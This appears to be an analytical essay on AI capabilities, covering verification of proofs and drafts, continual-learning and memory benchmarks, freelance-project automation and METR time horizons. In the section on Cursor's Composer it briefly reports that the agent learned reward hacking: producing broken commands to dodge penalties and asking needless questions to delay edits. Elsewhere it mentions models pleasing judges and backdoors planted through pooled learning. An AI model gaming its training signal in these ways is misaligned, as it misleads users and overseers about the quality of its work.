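The 3SUM algorithm combines ingredients that were more than 40 years old. That fits the view that much of the models' success comes from breadth, since a model that knows the whole literature can try combinations few people would think of. But finding the right combination was clearly an achievement, since two leading experts had looked in nearly the right place and missed it. Human mathematicians also work largely by combining known methods. These proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models can do more than repeat what they have seen, though neither is the kind of new science Byrnes has in mind.

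These proofs are also evidence that easy delegation doesn't explain everything. Nobody could have disproved the 3SUM assumption by giving a series of newcomers one failing test each. However, the models were much stronger than those Greenblatt used, and the companies may have used many copies. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI hasn't said how much computing the Hirsch proof took, what it asked the model to do or how much people steered the work. We therefore can't estimate *p*, and we don't know how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

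Checking alone can't produce a proof. The model also has to propose good approaches often enough for repeated attempts to succeed. If a proof required 100 choices with ten options each, there would be 10^100 possible paths, too many for any realistic number of copies to find the right one by chance. But if one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, 50,000 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof. Lean rejects the failed attempts, so experts only have to read the one that passes and confirm that its formal statement matches the original question. Without Lean, they would have to read thousands of long, mostly wrong arguments, and would probably give up.

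Reading everything is already a problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from OpenAI's repository in October, lists 188 papers by an internal model. At a week per paper, one expert would need more than three and a half years to check them. Some had no Lean version, and the repository carried a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### When judgment is the only check

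Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. Software can check that a ledger balances, but a balanced ledger can still have a payment in the wrong category. Whether an accountant should advise a client to restructure his firm depends on what the client wants and on what happens over the next ten years. A model could write 100 versions of that advice in minutes, but somebody would still have to choose one.

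Such work varies in quality instead of being simply right or wrong, so we need a different calculation. Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve. The best of 100 drafts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the judge's scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the draft she picks is on average only about 2.5 × *r* standard deviations better. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is about 0.75. A perfect judge would gain more than that by choosing from three drafts. Extra copies therefore add little when nobody can reliably recognize good work, and they add even less if the model has learned to please the judge.

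Software has this problem too when passing tests isn't enough. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes by criteria from open-source maintainers, who decide whether they would accept each change. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter grading explains only part of the drop. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition says models still have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated limits and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

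Greenblatt thought AIs had improved least at work with no good measure. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he wrote that they hadn't made much progress on tasks that are very hard to verify or conceptually tricky, such as original forecasts about the future of AI, and that their reasoning tended to be sloppy. He attributed this partly to limited ability and partly to training that rewarded the wrong things.

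AI research, on which the third answer depends, includes both kinds of work. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt lists some parts that are easy to check, such as writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. But most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments to check or takes judgment to design and interpret. Models have since beaten experts at designing small experiments in TasteVal, where a hidden test scores the final result. A company that wants to know whether a new training method works at full scale may have to pay for a huge training run, and it can't afford 100 of them.

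Greenblatt thought that AIs might still speed up research enormously if they became good enough at cheap, checkable experiments, because companies would find ways to replace large experiments with small ones. That hadn't happened by the time Epoch AI first tested whether AIs can automate AI research. Owen's (2026) answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* is "No", based on early evidence.

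## Notes and pooled experience in place of individual learning

When there is no quick way to check their work, people rely on experience. An accountant who has watched ten clients restructure their firms knows which kinds of advice went badly. A model with fixed parameters can do something similar only if the system around it stores the experience and supplies it when needed.

### Where a deployed system can keep a lesson

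The simplest place to keep a client's correction about deposits is the context window. If everything that led up to the correction stays there too, the model still has the details that didn't seem important at the time. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. But the model has to re-read everything in the window at every step. Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154*, reports that Anthropic cut its price for re-reading text the model has already processed by 75%, to 25 cents per million tokens. Even at that price, an assistant that carries 500,000 tokens of past work and takes 200 steps a day would re-read 100 million tokens, which would cost $25 a day, or $5,500 a working year. The window also fills up eventually, and accuracy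 can fall well before that, as it did with the long ledgers.

Written notes and files cost almost nothing to store and have no practical size limit. A search picks out a few relevant passages and puts them into the model's context. The search may miss the right note or find one that is out of date. Notes can also leave out the conditions under which they are true. For example, the note "Book deposits as liabilities" is harmful if it omits that the rule applies to only one client.

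A skill file holds a reusable procedure as instructions or code, such as a script that sorts a client's deposits. Someone has to write and test it, but each later use takes little effort. It suits procedures with a clear test, and it does damage when an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task.

Some lessons, such as an employer's taste in writing, are hard to put into words at all. Training on examples can store part of them in the parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. If *W* is a table of parameters with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted model uses

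*W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The addition contains 2*dr* numbers, compared with *d*² in the original table. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, that is 0.4% as many. By Transformer's comparison, an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so a developer can afford one per customer. Adapters work for small adjustments but not for large new skills. A firm can't read or correct one as it can a note, and it has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a new model.

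Updating the whole shared model can store anything training can teach, and every user benefits. But it costs much more, and new training tends to overwrite old skills. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for over 35 years. Developers limit it by mixing old examples with the new ones. They also have to retest each version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators now test a fixed model and assume customers will get the same one. Constant updates would undermine that assumption.

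### Agents with and without memory

Researchers can test whether stored experience helps by running an agent through the same series of tasks twice, once keeping everything from earlier tasks and once starting fresh on each task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this for six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

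The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement memory delivered:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it earned 15 of the 60 points it had been missing. The best system's gain was also about 25%. The table shows average gains and the cost of a run.

| How the agent kept its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
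|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4% ($30.40) | 20.1% ($18.40) |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% ($38.60) | 14.6% ($27.20) |
| Notepad that the agent rewrites | 18.2% ($31.50) | 7.8% ($14.30) |
| Mem0, which extracts and searches for memories | – | 20.2% ($18.30) |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | – | 8.6% ($62.80) |

Of the systems built specifically for memory, only Mem0 did about as well as the plain history. The margins of error are several points, so the ranking of the top systems is uncertain. Each series also had only tens of tasks, which favours keeping everything. Six months of office work would produce far too much text to keep.

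Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Claude Code, the coding agent in the Sonnet column, gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% on the database. In a series about disease outbreaks, no system learned much, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn. The agents seemed to follow chance correlations, and they tended to hold on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

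Keeping earlier sessions mostly made newer models faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, series of small machine-learning projects with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their earlier sessions were 24 points ahead of those that didn't on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

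Part of that early lead comes from the scoring, because an agent scores zero until it submits a working solution. Kimi K3, an open model, submitted its first one 9.2 minutes sooner with memory. Memory made the first working solutions hardly better for Opus 5 and no better on average for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving agents relevant lessons from earlier projects changed how they began and what they tried, but didn't reliably improve their final results. A faster start is worth money, but models were already fast, and the accountant's advantage is that experience makes her advice better.

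*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments, which cover 89 roles. In one series, an engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, patch the design, get security approval and write a notice to customers. The agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and it fails if it misses any of about 27 criteria. It can keep notes and skills throughout, but its parameters stay fixed.

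The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. Across all 17 systems, the feedback and second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete 24% of the series and pass 46% of all assignments. Opus 5's results were close to this, so its success rate apparently changed little over the course of a series. The later assignments are harder, which could hide some learning, but the agent reached them only in the series where it was already doing well, which could have the opposite effect. The scores are therefore a better measure of how well agents do connected work than of how much they learn from it.

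### How notes go bad

An agent that works for long enough has to condense its history. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps rewriting its experience as general lessons. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 ARC-AGI-style puzzles without any memory. The researchers showed it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

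Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the drop, since some of those successes were lucky. But on a larger set of 33 puzzles, averaged over ten runs, the success rate also fell, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it. The solutions were correct throughout, so the rewriting must have caused the drop. The model grouped unrelated puzzles, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or drew a general rule from a few nearly identical cases.

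Zhang and colleagues then let newer models inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps:

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Notes helped every model at first and then helped less. Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain, while GPT-5.5 ended up scoring lower than it would have without notes. The scores are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 test puzzles, so a ten-point change may reflect only five puzzles. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes similar results beyond puzzles, in several other tests, and concludes that memory without controls can be worse than none.

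One remedy is to keep the original records. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose what to keep, the agents mostly kept whole past attempts and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize after every round. But the records keep growing, so this only postpones the need to condense them.

Testing each lesson before saving it has produced more lasting gains. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which the same families of problem kept coming back. The system tested each proposed skill, filed it under one family and retrieved it only for that family. Over 27 series, its average performance was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Using a single memory for all tasks did slightly worse than never updating, because skills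 that helped with one family hurt others. The gain is modest, and code repair has automatic tests and recognizable families of problem, both of which are missing when the task is advising on how to restructure a firm.

#### When the work itself is the memory

Agents that work on one program for a long time also inherit their own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs and extend each one over several stages, for 196 stages in total. One program was a tool for searching Python code, which the agent then had to extend to other programming languages and new kinds of search. Every stage began with a fresh session, so the agent had only the existing code to work from, and it never saw the tests.

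GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. No agent passed every stage of any program. This standard is harsh because an early mistake can make all the later stages fail too. But even the share of stages where the main new features worked fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

The code also got worse. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in a few tangled functions, and in 75.5% a larger share of the code became redundant or duplicated. Human code in 473 open-source Python projects also deteriorated, but less often and more slowly. Telling agents to write clean code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline, and it raised the cost per stage by about 12%.

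A programmer who had stayed with the project would remember why she chose the original design, and might see when to replace it. The agents in this test had no record of such reasons, so notes might have helped. The test also used models from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

### What companies have released

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that 2026 would be the year continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer. Early that year, Lawfare reported that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. In August, Patel still described continual learning as a future development, and the agents in *Continual Learning Exam* and in Qin and colleagues' test all had fixed parameters. Most customers can buy a better system of notes, but not a model that learns from use.

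Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called "dreaming" in May, as a research preview. Between jobs, a scheduled process searches the past sessions of a customer's agents for repeated mistakes and shared preferences, then reorganizes the notes. Customers can review the changes before they take effect, which seems wise given how repeated rewriting damaged notes in the puzzle tests. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests at Harvey, which uses the agents for legal work. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. The lessons included workarounds for particular file types, which are easy to write down.

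Cursor, the company behind the Tab tool, goes further and updates the model's parameters. It trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to the agent's work, and can release a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the results for Composer 1.5, users' code kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays shortened by 10.3%. The agent also learned to cheat, sometimes producing broken commands to avoid a penalty or asking needless questions to put off making an edit. The model does learn from deployment this way, but it learns what programmers in general accept rather than how a particular firm works.

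More ambitious designs are still at the research stage. Google's Titans adds a small module that changes its own parameters when it encounters surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, another Google design, has some layers that learn quickly and others that change slowly to protect old knowledge. The model built on it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests didn't cover learning new skills in a real workplace.

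### Does the millionth copy learn anything new?

If learning from deployment worked well, one model could in principle learn every digital job at once. If its copies kept the books of a million firms, they might see every week a kind of fraud that an accountant sees perhaps once in her career, and every copy could then recognize it.

Patel expects diminishing returns once the first thousand AI consultants have learned the job. In his December 2025 essay, he guessed that the benefit of pooling experience might follow a power law in the number of copies. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site accepted this for consulting but replied that many other jobs involve many different rare situations. In AI research, the commenter argued, even the billionth copy would see something important that all the others had missed. Rare cases matter a great deal to a firm that wants to replace its staff with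 AI, though they may not matter much to one that uses AI to help its staff.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the *r*th most common situation in a job occurs in proportion to 1/*r*^*s*, with *s* greater than 1. After *N* cases, the copies will have met most situations that come up more often than once in *N* cases, which means roughly the first *N*^(1/*s*) on the list. The share of work that is still unfamiliar is then roughly proportional to

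1 / *N*^(1 − 1/*s*)

This is a power law, as Patel guessed. If *s* is 2, a thousand times as many copies make the unfamiliar share about 32 times smaller, and a few thousand copies soon run out of important things to learn. If *s* is 1.1, the same increase only cuts the unfamiliar share roughly in half. With a tail this long, even a million copies keep meeting new situations, so pooling their experience remains useful, but the model stays unprepared for much of the work.

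The formula assumes that meeting a situation once is enough to learn how to handle it. A model that needs 100 examples needs about 100 times as many cases to become equally well prepared, so pooling experience makes up for poor sample efficiency only if there are enough copies. Pooling doesn't help with facts that only one office has.

Pooling also gives every user some influence over the model everyone else uses. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a hidden backdoor or a malicious tendency in a model that learns from all of them. He says he knows of little research on keeping such a model well behaved.

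### Sharing data and keeping it private

Copies can pool their experience only if their employers allow it. Forethought suggests offering firms that refuse a very high price. What an AI company learns from one firm is useful across the whole economy, so it could pay more than that firm ever expects to earn and still profit. But some owners want to run their own business, and others may hold out for more money.

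A version that only one firm can use would protect that firm's methods but lose most of the benefit of pooling. Suppose 100 insurers each settle 2,000 claims a year, and one claim in 10,000 involves an unusual dispute. A model shared by all of them would handle 20 of these disputes a year, while one used by a single insurer would handle one every five years.

Patel expects AI companies to push for sharing anyway. They might charge less to customers who let the model train on their sessions, or keep their best models from those who don't. Customers also have reason to be careful because a model with months of experience at a firm is hard to replace. Switching suppliers would be like firing an employee who knows the business and training a new one, so the supplier could raise its prices.

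Private versions are also expensive to run. To produce the next token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each one for many requests before loading the next. Let *m* be the number of multiplications the chip can do in the time it takes to load one parameter, *P* the total number of parameters and *A* the number that each token uses. Loading and calculating take the same time when the number of simultaneous requests is

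*m* × *P* / *A*

With fewer requests, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. For a modern AI chip, *m* is around 300. DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which gives roughly 5,400 requests. This ignores the memory each conversation uses, but it fits Patel's estimate of more than 2,400. A single user would leave the chip's computing power idle more than 99% of the time, which accounts for his penalty of over 100 times.

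If each employee had five requests running at all times, a firm would need 480 employees to reach even 2,400 simultaneous requests. Most firms are much smaller, and their agents don't work around the clock. Adapters avoid most of this cost because thousands of customers can use the same loaded parameters at once, with each adding only its own small tables.

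## How agents do on whole projects

Tests built from whole projects, such as freelance jobs, measure an AI agent's advantages and weaknesses together. To deliver a finished piece of work, the agent can draw on broad knowledge, work quickly and have another copy criticize the result, but it also has to combine several skills on a job it has never done before.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. Each has a brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were about 11.5 hours and $200.

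Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers first tried detailed scoring lists, but some work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

| Agent | Automation rate | Accepted projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
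| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a 16.1% completion rate for Fable 5 on the benchmark's freelance projects. Evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects by then, because the US government had restricted access to the model. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, later listed 15.8%.

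Evaluators in the original study agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of AI work that evaluators had accepted, which is a better safeguard.

### Better models and better equipment

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from the set-up. The first agents had one hour per project and a computer with little relevant software installed (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). The three newest models had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. They also worked with a critic, a separate agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the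 money ran out (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

The critic is a practical use of parallel copies, and the Center for AI Safety says it improved the results. But better equipment can't explain all of the improvement. Opus 4.5 had more software and much more time than the first agents, yet it scored only 3.75%. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up, though with a larger budget.

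That budget was up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, well below the $633 a person charges on average. But most attempts fail. If a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a person when it fails, its 15.8% success rate reduces what she spends on people by 0.158 × $633, or about $100 per project. Trying Fable 5 on every project would therefore save money only if the average attempt cost less than $100, before counting the time she spends inspecting the result. For Opus 4.8, the break-even cost is about $53, just above its $50 cap.

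This assumes that the AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but the first agents did better on cheap ones. Manus's six accepted projects were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average price. On the other hand, a client who knew which jobs suited the AI could save much more by giving it only those.

### What went wrong

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations of the first agents. One piece of work could have several problems.

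| Problem | Share of AI work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from each angle |

The inconsistencies look most like poor skill integration. An agent could produce convincing pictures of a house without keeping the design the same from one to the next. Poor skill integration may also explain the floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, though an agent that misread the sketch would make the same mistake.

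Missing tools probably explain many of the short videos and broken files. The agents made video with Google's Veo 3, which produces clips of about eight seconds, so for a longer film they had to plan and join dozens of clips. Poor vision seems a likelier cause of the childlike drawings, since an agent that can't see what is wrong with a picture can't fix it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites. The successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts, where an agent could work mostly with text or a single generated image or sound.

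These categories don't cleanly separate the causes, and they describe agents from 2025. Fable 5 still had some of the same problems. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, it made a much better model than earlier AIs, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety shows this ring, an advertisement and a set of floor plans, and says a client wouldn't accept any of the three as finished work. For the floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

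An inspector had to open the 3D file to notice this, which is one reason AI judges did badly. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened files in the proper programs, and adjusted it until its results for older models matched the human ones. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. So people accepted at most about 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a firm could use one like it to choose between two AIs, but would need a person to decide whether to send the work to a client.

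### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), rises much faster than the automation rate. It measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays people with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When there is no usable time, METR uses an estimate. Because these people are new to the project, a two-hour task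 is one a new hire could do in two hours, and an employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

A task also has to hang together, so METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks most of the results. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

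Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

METR first published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026 it removed a term in the fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The corrected 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the corrected 80% horizon is a little over an hour.

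Both numbers are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

The test was also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. A horizon of several days or weeks calculated from these tasks is therefore an extrapolation.

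The trend in the 50% horizon is better established than its level. From 2019 to 2025, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2023, it has doubled about every 131 days on the newer tasks. But each doubling may not mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

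### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, whatever the task is. If the risk is *λ* per minute, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

*p* = e^(−*λt*)

This falls to 50% at *t* = 0.693/*λ* and to 80% at *t* = 0.223/*λ*, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should be nearly four hours, but it is little more than an hour. The actual ratio is about 0.1 with the corrected figures, up from 0.07 with the original ones.

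One explanation is that some kinds of task are much harder for the model than others of the same length. Imagine that 16% of tasks are beyond it however short they are. On the rest it has a constant risk of failure, low enough that it finishes half of all 16-hour tasks. Its overall chance of success, with *t* in hours, is

0.84 × 0.5^(*t*/16)

That gives a success rate of 50% at 12 hours and 80% at about 1.1 hours, close to the figures for Opus 4.6. The success rate falls to nearly 80% almost immediately because of the hopeless tasks, then declines slowly because the model is reliable at the others. Real tasks presumably vary in difficulty by degrees instead of falling into two groups, but any large spread has a similar effect.

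A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon could also be a statistical artifact. METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, for a ratio of about 0.23. Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, and METR's very uncertain correction for them would lower the 50% horizon by about 30% and might raise the 80% horizon by 20%. If both adjustments applied in full, the ratio would be about 0.4, above the 0.32 expected if the risk of failure were constant, so the ratio alone is only suggestive.

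Repeated attempts are much better evidence. GPT-5's 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

Extra attempts probably wouldn't help on the tasks GPT-5 always failed. But an employer who found out which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, even though it succeeded only half the time on average.

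Agents' performance was even more uneven on the Remote Labor Index. Their success rate rose slightly with the time a project would take a human, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon. The agents failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

### Office work and professional documents

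Agents score much higher on work that is mainly research and writing. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people in those occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a client price quotation that meets international health standards. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

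By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. This is a strong result, measured against human work. But Brand and Burnham point out that it isn't clear how the experts judged. A client who had to use a quotation might care more about one wrong price than about the layout. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast of a period that has since passed, so the AI may be able to look up what happened.

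*GDPval-AA*, a version run by Artificial Analysis, compares AIs with each other. In August, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported an Elo score of 1,861 for Opus 5 on the test's second edition, over 100 points ahead of Fable 5. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Opus 5 led by 146 points, which corresponds to winning about 70%. These results are signs of rapid progress since February, but they don't measure whether either model does the work better than an employer's staff.

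In APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the data supplier Mercor, the AI has to find the information it needs. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours on average. In one, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The folder it works from contains the details of the breach, but also files on another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, at 30%.

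That score is probably lower than it would be in an ordinary office, because APEX-Agents used AI models to help make its tasks harder and required agents to manage 79 specialized tools. Many of those tools did things a model could do more easily by writing code.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the AI receives | Who judges | Human time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks (version 1.1) | Clear instructions | Mostly a program | Seconds to over 20 hours | Opus 4.6: 50% at 12 hours |
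| GDPval | Only relevant material | Experts, against a professional's work | 7 hours on average | GPT-5.2 Pro: 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Relevant and irrelevant files | An AI with a list of facts | 2 hours on average | Opus 4.6: 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Only relevant material | Evaluators, against a professional's work | 29 hours on average | Opus 4.6: 4%; Fable 5: 15.8% |

How long a task takes a person explains surprisingly little of this. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance of completing a two-hour software task, but it completed 30% of the two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents. Its chance on the curve falls to about 50% for software tasks that take 11.5 hours. That is the median length of a project in the Remote Labor Index, where Opus 4.6 completed 4% of projects.

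All these tests give the AI fixed instructions and let it submit its work only once. In most jobs, people ask questions and start again when they learn that the client wants something else. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking with the client, working in a team, or waiting months for results. Freelancers often start with little background too, so the setup is a fairer test of freelancing than of employment. But an AI could complete all 240 projects and still be unable to learn a client's habits over a year, the ability that Patel and other supporters of the second answer care about most.

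**Checking.** METR's agents can usually run their code to see whether it works. This advantage also explains Greenblatt's much longer horizons for easily checked software. An agent making an advertisement has to judge for itself whether the animation looks professional. If it can't tell, working faster or trying again won't help much.

An agent may do each part of a project fairly well and still fail at the whole. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client rejects it if any one of them is bad. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time, independently, will satisfy the client only 16% of the time. At 90% per part, that rises to 35%, and at 95%, to 60%. Modest improvements in each skill could therefore raise the automation rate a lot, but one persistent weakness, such as poor vision, could keep it low even if every other skill became perfect.

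**The standard of acceptance** probably doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since in both, people compare AI work with a professional's. The gap may instead arise because most Remote Labor Index projects require pictures, sound or 3D models, which AI handles less well than text. The standard matters more in software. On FrontierCode 2.0, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, working code gets no credit if it fails one of the maintainers' essential criteria. This standard applies to one change at a time, so an agent could meet it every time and still leave a project hard to maintain after 50 changes.

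### Closer to a real job

METR's new tests in November included longer tasks and more tasks that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement overall, with some abilities continuing to grow exponentially.

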